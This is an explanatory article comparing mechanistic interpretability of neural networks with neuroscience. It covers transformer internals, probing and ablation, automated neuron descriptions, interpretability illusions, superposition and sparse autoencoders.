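# Mechanistic interpretability as a neuroscience of neural networks: correlation, intervention and their limits

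## How is studying a neural network like studying a brain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its output. Researchers measure the network's internal parts while it runs, look for parts whose activity correlates with something recognisable, such as a plural noun or a sentence in French, and then change those parts to see how the output changes. Neuroscientists have studied brains in much the same way for about a century. Many of the methods and mistakes in one field have direct counterparts in the other.

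### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. What it computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which set how strongly each part affects the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to pick good values by hand. Developers start with random values and have the network predict the next word of some text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. The network goes through this process trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. In that article, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener has watered and weeded around but still doesn't understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations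 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly describes networks as grown rather than built.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. A language model's developers chose the training problem (predict the next word) and can write down every multiplication in the implementation. They are missing the algorithm by which the finished model comes to prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject, because they did not write it. Training encoded it somewhere in the parameter values.

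### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes its parts easy to separate.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. At each position in the text, the token's embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model takes as input and adds to. This total is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The rest of the model is a stack of layers,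 each with an attention stage and an MLP stage. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The vector for "bat" may at first contain information about both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier, heads can bring over information that shows which meaning is intended. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. A head computes vⱼ = Vxⱼ at each position, forms the weighted average rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ for the current position i, and adds Orᵢ to the stream there, where V and O are learned matrices. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ sum to 1 over j, and the head computes them by comparing positions i and j using two other learned matrices. Because A determines where a head takes information from, while V and O determine what it takes and passes on, a researcher can study the two separately.

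The MLP (multilayer perceptron) stage contains the model's neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. The stage then multiplies a vector specific to that neuron by the activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP stage typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. This crowding makes the superposition hypothesis plausible, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

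After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, giving a token t with logit zₜ the probability exp(zₜ)/Σₛ exp(zₛ). If "are" has a logit of 3 and "is" a logit of 1, "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "is". In the main phase of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss. Developers then train the model further, with other objectives, to follow instructions.

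One property of this design matters a great deal to the experimenter. Since every part adds to the stream (leaving aside a rescaling step), the final vector is a sum:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A researcher can measure how much a single term contributed to the logit of "are", or can remove the term. Removing it also changes the terms from later layers, because those layers receive the altered total. If the researcher removes every layer, only the embedding and the last matrix remain, and such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

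### Correlation and intervention

Researchers may measure a single neuron, an attention head or a combination of neurons. The word "unit" covers all of these. A unit's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

In a correlational study, the researcher runs the network on many inputs without altering it, records the unit's activation on each, and checks whether the activation correlates with some property of the input or output. In an intervention, the researcher keeps the input the same, sets the unit's activation to a chosen value, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the output with that of the unaltered run. The size of the effect is the change in some chosen measure, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

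An experimenter who controls the input, for example by showing a cat a bar of light at one angle and then another, learns what causes a cell to fire. But no amount of recording can show what the firing causes in turn. To find that out, the experimenter has to intervene on the cell itself.

Most of the tools of mechanistic interpretability have older counterparts in brain science, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) discusses them at length.

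| What the researcher does | In a brain | In a neural network | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records one unit's responses | Microelectrode at a single cell | Reading off activations | Correlation |
| Predicts a property from many units at once | Decoding, for instance from brain scans | Probe: a small classifier trained on activations | Correlation |
| Takes a part away | Lesion, or temporary silencing with light (optogenetics) or magnetic pulses | Ablation: setting an activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input | Intervention |
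| Puts in activity from another situation | Almost never feasible | Activation patching: copying an activation from one run into another | Intervention |
| Adds activity | Electrical or optogenetic stimulation | Steering: adding a vector to the activations | Intervention |

Some of these pairs are very close. Keller and Eisenmann call the linear probe essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a standard way of decoding brain scans. The two methods differ in their data. A probe gets every artificial neuron separately, whereas a voxel, the smallest volume that a scan typically resolves, is about 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

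A few researchers now directly compare the effects of damage in language models and human brains. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson (2026) used data from 410 people with aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke to build models that predict where a person's brain is damaged from the errors they make. Fridriksson then perturbed the layers of language models and gave them the same clinical tests as the patients, to estimate where damage in a human brain would produce similar errors. Similar errors need not come from similar computations, and Fridriksson leaves to further work whether they do in this case.

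### A ladder of claims

Researchers can easily read too much into a result of either kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the claims that a result might support, drawing many of their examples from neuroscience. Four of these claims form a ladder, ordered by strength. A study can start on any rung, and Hu and colleagues expect researchers to move back and forth between rungs. As an invented example, suppose that a unit in the middle of a language model is active whenever the subject of the sentence is plural.

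The weakest claim is that the unit's activation contains information about whether a word is singular or plural. A probe that predicts this from the activation, on sentences outside its training set, is good evidence for that claim but not for any stronger one.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. To test this, the researcher has to remove or change the information and watch the output. If the model uses the information, it should lose some of its preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Information can be present without being used. Scientists can decode the category of object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

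A still stronger claim is that the unit has a particular causal role, which requires knowing what operation it performs as well as that changing it matters. The unit may carry the subject's number to the verb, or it may only raise the logit of "are". Alternatively, later layers might need its output to be in some normal range, so that disturbing it does general damage. Ablation lowers the logit of "are" in all three cases, so a larger ablation effect would not distinguish them. The researcher needs a test whose result would differ between them. If the unit carries number, ablating it should also impair predictions of "were" and "have" but leave predictions unrelated to number unchanged.

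Experiments on zebra finches show that interventions can be badly misleading. Briefly silencing a certain song region makes singing break down at once, but if experimenters destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Artificial neural networks recover in a similar way, called compensation, in which other parts make up for a unit that a researcher has removed.

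The highest-level claim is that several roles are organised in a given way. An experiment on mice that were planning a movement illustrates the evidence this requires. Neurons in a motor area on each side of the brain show activity that predicts the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore the other. Neither the one-sided experiment alone nor any amount of recording could have established this.

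Each step up the ladder therefore needs its own evidence. A more accurate probe is still only evidence that the information is present. The choices of unit and measurement also affect every rung. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the unit as a hypothesis. The measurement matters because activation patching, for example, can give different results with a different metric.

### What is easier than in a brain, and what differs

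Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of cells, with noise and for a limited time, while interpretability researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs and return the next day to the same, unchanged neurons. They can also read all of a network's weights, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. They can set any activation to any value. Finally, they can all study the same network. Olah's collaborators, for example, all knew unit 4c:447 of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector and could build on one another's findings about it.

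Some of these advantages have held up less well than others. Olah also pointed out that the early visual stages of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, against some 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex, so people could study every one. Language models are too large for that. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that models with billions of parameters have millions of neurons, with no agreed way to tell which of them deserve attention. Researchers can also only study the same network if its weights are public. Companies keep the weights of the strongest models private, so outsiders cannot experiment on their internals.

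Complete access to a neural network does not by itself explain how the network works. According to *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and interpretability borrow from each other, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. A circuit of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets that a researcher could silence. Real networks may require fewer interventions, but neuroscience methods have struggled to explain even a simple microprocessor, whose workings engineers know completely.

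Brains and neural networks also differ in structure. Evolution gave the brain cell types and areas that sit in roughly the same place in everyone, such as the patch of cortex that responds to faces. A transformer repeats the same layer design from bottom to top, and before training nothing distinguishes one neuron's job from another's. Even after training, few parts are dedicated regions. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the University of Southern California, Berkeley and elsewhere looked for separate language functions by imitating different kinds of aphasia. They could tie functions to particular circuits and directions, but these overlapped heavily between kinds of aphasia. He and colleagues suggest that functions may be harder to localise in networks than in brains because biological learning, if it relies more on local signals, may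 produce more separate modules. This is a conjecture, but it counts against the idea that networks are easier to study in every respect.

Signals also travel differently in a language model than in a brain. Within one forward pass, a single run from input to logits, they go only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Brains have many connections that run backward, which many neuroscientists credit with abilities such as recognising a half-hidden object. A language model does have a loop through its text, since each token it produces is added to the input for the next pass. Some brain theories, including some versions of the global workspace theory of consciousness, rely on sustained feedback, and anyone who applies one to a language model has to say what serves as that feedback.

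### From single cells to language models

In the 1920s Edgar Adrian recorded the impulses of single nerve fibres, and around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. Continuing cell by cell could in principle lead to the half-joking "grandmother neuron", which fires only for one's grandmother. Later neuroscientists put more weight on what many cells carry jointly. Hu and colleagues describe a very similar progression in research on image networks. By 2014 researchers had found simple visual features in early layers and units for whole objects in later ones, and by 2018 others had shown that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Much of the work on explaining networks in those years used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to an output,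 without examining what happened inside the network. Davies and Khakzar liken this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response and left the mind out. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, instead looked for algorithms in the connections between an image network's neurons.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models in 2021. They began with toy transformers of at most two layers, and left out MLP neurons partly because they had had much less success with them. Later researchers studied full-sized models and increasingly analysed features that a second network learns to pick out, rather than neurons. Researchers have not settled on one comparison for this work. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the parameters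 as the binary code. More recently, Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, called it "very much a biological type of analysis", in remarks that Futurism reported.

The word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. The narrowest requires a causal claim, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, one naming a particular research community and the other the whole field of interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a strict definition with four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing each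 step from cause to effect without gaps, and falsifiable, so that some observation could prove it wrong. By this standard, a successful probe is not yet a mechanistic explanation, and neither is an ablation that shows only that a unit matters.

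## What do we learn from the inputs that make a unit respond?

The simplest correlational study of a unit is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the ten or twenty that activate the unit most. If these top-activating examples have something in common, the researcher can guess what the unit responds to. The researcher then needs to test this guess on new inputs, including some that almost fit it. In a language model, a unit has an activation at every token, so researchers usually rank passages by the unit's highest activation in each and mark the tokens where it is most active.

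### Tuning and face cells

Neuroscientists do something similar but more complete when they measure a cell's tuning. For a cell that responds to edges, they show edges at many angles and plot the firing rate against the angle. The peak of this tuning curve is the cell's preferred angle, and its width shows how quickly the response falls off around it. Top-activating examples show only the peak. A unit that responds only to faces could have the same top twenty images as one that responds to most images and slightly more to faces. Both would also count as face-selective by the usual definition in brain imaging, which *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) criticises for this reason.

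Neuroscientists have also drawn strong conclusions from the stimulus a cell responds to most. In the 1960s and 1970s, as Hu and colleagues recount, some proposed that "gnostic" cells (the serious version of the grandmother neuron) and newly found face cells explained how the brain represents objects. But unlike a grandmother neuron, a face cell responds to many different faces, and many other cells respond to the same face. Researchers needed lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation to show that face-selective cells affect how an animal or person perceives faces, and they still did not know what the cells compute.

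Brain researchers also check their labels on new inputs. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, built models that predict how the brain's face, place and body areas respond to unfamiliar images. They could then test each area's label rigorously by screening far more images than a person could view in a scanner and by synthesising new ones.

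In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how well units in image networks match visual concepts, instead of having a researcher judge by eye. Each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in a picture. They marked the positions where the filter's activation was in its top 1% and used a separate network to outline the objects. A unit's score for a concept is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. In a network trained only to name scenes, such as "runway" or "ski resort", one filter matched airplanes best, though no training label named airplanes as objects. On a new image collection, a threshold on this filter's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

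The filter's overlap score was only 9%, however. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises an earlier version of the method because, even in the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units overlapped any concept by more than 4%. "Airplane detector" therefore fairly summarises what the filter can be used for, but only loosely describes when it is active.

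### Descriptions written by language models

Describing neurons by hand is slow. An expert in one project took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, would take some 27,500 hours. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to give the job to other language models. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, refined it at the research lab Transluce and applied it to every neuron in the Llama model. Their procedure for each neuron was as follows:

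1. Run the Llama model on chat transcripts and web pages, and keep the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show 10 to 20 of these passages to a second model, the explainer, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. Repeat this 25 times with different selections to get a pool of candidates.
3. Give a third model, the simulator, one of the descriptions and some new passages without their activations. For each token, the simulator predicts an activation from 0 to 10.
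4. Compare the predictions with the true activations, and keep the description that predicts best.

The score in the last step is the Pearson correlation. If aᵢ is the neuron's true activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens in the new passages, then

r = Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer's suggestions included mentions of stability or reliability, which scored 0.08, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron was apparently responding to a string of letters, and the explainer had at first mistakenly relied on what some of the words mean.

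OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and described all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than human describers. Choi and colleagues report that GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.151. Their own descriptions of 100 Llama neurons averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who could also revise each description to raise its score, and cost about five cents per neuron. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not measure progress exactly, because the two projects differed in the model described, the text and the simulator. The simulator alone makes a large difference. When Choi and colleagues replaced their simulator, which they had trained for the task, with an ordinary language model, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and the human's 0.34.

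The score measures how well a reader of the description could predict the neuron's activation on a particular mix of text. Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones. The random passages lower the score of a description so broad that it fits almost anything, but they contain few near misses. A description such as "references to the Bible" could score well even if the neuron doesn't respond to half of all biblical references, as long as those are missing from the 25 passages. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

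*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests OpenAI's descriptions more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron is active on all the inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. More recent methods try to describe a neuron's separate uses. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the activating texts into clusters and describes each one.

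### A meaning that changes with the dataset

A description can also pass a test on new passages and still fail on a different kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, a 2018 language model, and reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the final layer. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and mostly described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident interpretation.

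To see how common this was, the researchers took 25 units and 33 random directions in activation space, and collected the ten sentences that most activated each one, with each list drawn from one of four text collections. Two annotators read these lists mixed with sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists from units but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real. However, the lists from random directions had patterns just as often (82%), and a single unit had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

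Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that resemble one another. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a city probably look alike because they are near each other, and those in another city probably share a different style, but north doesn't represent either style. Annotators also contributed, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

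Some meanings did persist when the text changed. The researchers looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased. Within any one collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend. About 2% showed it in all four collections, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

These units were coordinates of the model's final vector for a sentence, rather than the MLP neurons that OpenAI and Transluce described. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which can lead training to align a feature with it, so random directions might not compare as well with MLP neurons. But the advice to search several datasets applies to any unit. Dipani and Ratan Murty found a similar dependence on the dataset in image networks, where two standard sets of test images identified very different groups of "selective" units, whereas the areas that such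 tests identify in human brains are stable.

### Selective units and important units

Suppose that a description is accurate on every kind of text. The network may still not depend much on the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers with an index based on ones from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

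Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class of image it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

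In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a less selective unit tended to do more harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network, highly selective units were also no more important than other units.

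Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that responds to fur would be easy to interpret but would have a low selectivity index, because cats, dogs and horses all have fur. Their measure of damage also averaged over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit hardly affects a network's overall accuracy, but finds that it can significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes.

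Bau and colleagues measured how removing units from a scene network affected its accuracy on individual classes. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. When they removed the four units, out of 512 in the layer, that individually mattered most to this task, accuracy fell to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, but lowered accuracy over all 365 types of scene only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose these units for their importance before looking at what they responded to, so the experiment shows that important units can be interpretable but does not show that an interpretable unit will be important.

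In another experiment, they took a network that generates pictures of churches and found the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in its pictures. Removing these units cut the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. When they forced 20 "door" units to be active, doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky. This is strong evidence that the units help to produce what they correlate with. Since nearly half the tree area remained, other units must produce trees too.

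Such redundancy can also make a unit look unimportant when researchers remove it alone. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos also object that removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up found that networks with less selective units were more robust to corrupted images.

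Hu and colleagues cite Dipani and Ratan Murty alongside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. But Dipani and Ratan Murty tested how well the activations of image networks predict human brain scans. When they removed the units selective for faces, bodies or scenes, the predictions changed little, and when they used only those units, the predictions became much worse. They did not measure how well the networks themselves performed without the selective units.

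*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines learned features in a language model that has to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Each feature is active for a particular name. Removing a feature lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Yet with fifteen such features removed, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ways of choosing features in four language models. In all 28 combinations of model and task, removing features chosen by their estimated contribution to the output had larger effects than removing features chosen by correlation. Selectivity is therefore not a reliable way to find the parts of a model that matter.

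### Weaker activations and outputs

Top-activating examples also leave out most of a unit's activity. If a neuron had an activation of 10 on legal citations and 4 on ordinary dates, and dates were a thousand times as common, the top twenty examples would all be legal citations. But if the neuron's effect were proportional to its activation, its total effect through dates would be 400 times as large. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and sometimes found that a model's behaviour depended on activations well below those of the top examples. The usual score does not detect this bias, because most of its test passages are top-activating too. It would help to sample passages from the whole range of activations, including negative values, which neurons in many current models can have. In the Llama model, one neuron was most positive on mentions of the east of a region and most negative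 on places in the Pacific Northwest.

The strongest activations may still deserve the most attention. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in a recent model have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. But even 3% of a large corpus is far more text than twenty passages.

A list of activating inputs, like any recording, doesn't show what the unit does to the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The activating texts would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher can multiply the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream by the model's final matrix. This shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises directly, and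 in the first case these should be capitalised words. If the neuron works mainly through later layers, the researcher has to intervene on it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores a description by how well it accounts for the effects of intervening on a feature. Some features that seem to have no clear meaning from their inputs can be interpreted by their effects.

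## Should researchers study neurons, directions or learned features?

A researcher must decide what counts as a unit before finding out what it responds to, because a trained network does not come with its units marked. The Llama model that Transluce described has 14,336 neurons in each layer. A researcher could study them one at a time, look for informative directions in the space of their activations, or train a second network to extract features from them. Each option rests on a hypothesis about how the network divides its computation. If that hypothesis is wrong, accurate descriptions of every unit could still give a poor account of how the network works.

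The architecture makes some units more natural to study than others. The residual stream has no special coordinates. Rotating every vector in the stream and changing the surrounding matrices to match would not change the model's output (again ignoring the rescaling step), but each coordinate would then hold a mixture of the old ones. This may be why the coordinates of BERT's final vector had patterns no more often than random directions did.

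MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair 45° counterclockwise before the ReLU and back afterwards gives (1, −1) instead. Because rotation changes the result, training can encourage features to align with individual neurons. Researchers call coordinates with this property a privileged basis.

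### Why a neuron might respond to unrelated things

Even so, many neurons did not seem to match any feature a person would recognize. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for several years their main explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built models small enough for researchers to understand superposition fully. It occurred in these models when the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

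Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. It can give them directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a combination of features by adding their vectors, and reads one back by taking the dot product of the total with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | A reads as | B reads as | C reads as |
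|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the dot products with B and C are both −0.5, but the ReLU removes this interference. When A and B are both active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the network can't recover any of them.

The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature will have more than one, but if each is active on half of all inputs, half of all inputs will have more than one. Extra dimensions also reduce interference. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so a network could store far more than 4,096 features with slight interference between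 any two.

If the two coordinates in the example were neurons, the first would have an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. It would help store all three, although its top-activating examples would contain only A.

Superposition is not the only reason a neuron might respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose that two neurons store only two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and a researcher who rotated the axes by 45° would find one feature on each. The inputs may also share a property that the researcher has missed.

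### Mixed neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists had met the same puzzle much earlier. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory, often respond to several aspects of a task at once, a property called mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that saw two objects one after the other and then had to recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many cells responded to particular combinations of the task, the first object and the second object in ways that no sum of separate responses could explain. Even after the researchers removed the cells' individual preferences for one aspect of the task from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the cells' combined activity.

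Such combinations are useful when, for example, a downstream cell should fire if exactly one of two conditions, P and Q, holds. Thresholding a weighted sum of a P cell and a Q cell cannot do this. Adding a third cell that fires only when both hold makes it possible, because P + Q − 2(P and Q) is 1 when exactly one holds and 0 otherwise. Mixed cells of this kind increase the number of dimensions along which the population's activity varies. Rigotti and colleagues found fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

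In superposition, a network mixes features so that it can represent more of them than it has neurons, which causes interference between them. The prefrontal cells seem instead to mix features because the combinations make later computation easier. A neuron that responds to a mixture is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons to represent each feature separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

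If a network does store features along overlapping directions, a researcher needs some way to find those directions without knowing what the features are. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. It consists of an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list of feature activations:

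f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a learned matrix, and b and c are learned vectors. The list f is much longer than x, often by a factor of eight or more. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions dₖ, one for each feature:

x̂ = b + Σₖ fₖdₖ

Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣₖfₖ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most of the fₖ to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each x with a few features. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that a description with few active features will also be the one the network uses.

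Researchers then name each feature the way they name a neuron, based on the texts where fₖ is highest and the tokens whose logits dₖ raises.

In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, hoping to resolve superposition. The same year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater scored the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

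In 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* did the same for the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, since its effect on the output matched what activated it. But about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text, and nobody could say whether the rest were the features that Claude used.

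### What the learned features leave out

The sparsity penalty can itself cause the autoencoder to learn directions that don't match the network's features. In the example with three features in two dimensions, A + B is the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An autoencoder with directions for A and B needs a total activation of 2 to rebuild this vector, while one with a separate direction for "A and B together" needs only 1. If A and B occur together often enough, training will favour the separate direction, even if the network always handles A and B independently.

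*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found a feature that was active on words starting with "s" but not on "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. A researcher who saw only the top examples would have given the first feature a simple label and could not have predicted its exceptions. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones, with no obvious point at which to stop.

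The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each had 131,000 features, but only about 30% appeared in both. This low overlap suggests that autoencoders don't simply recover one set of features already present in the network. Each run may find a different part of some larger set, but then no single dictionary is complete. Autoencoders also yield plausible features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

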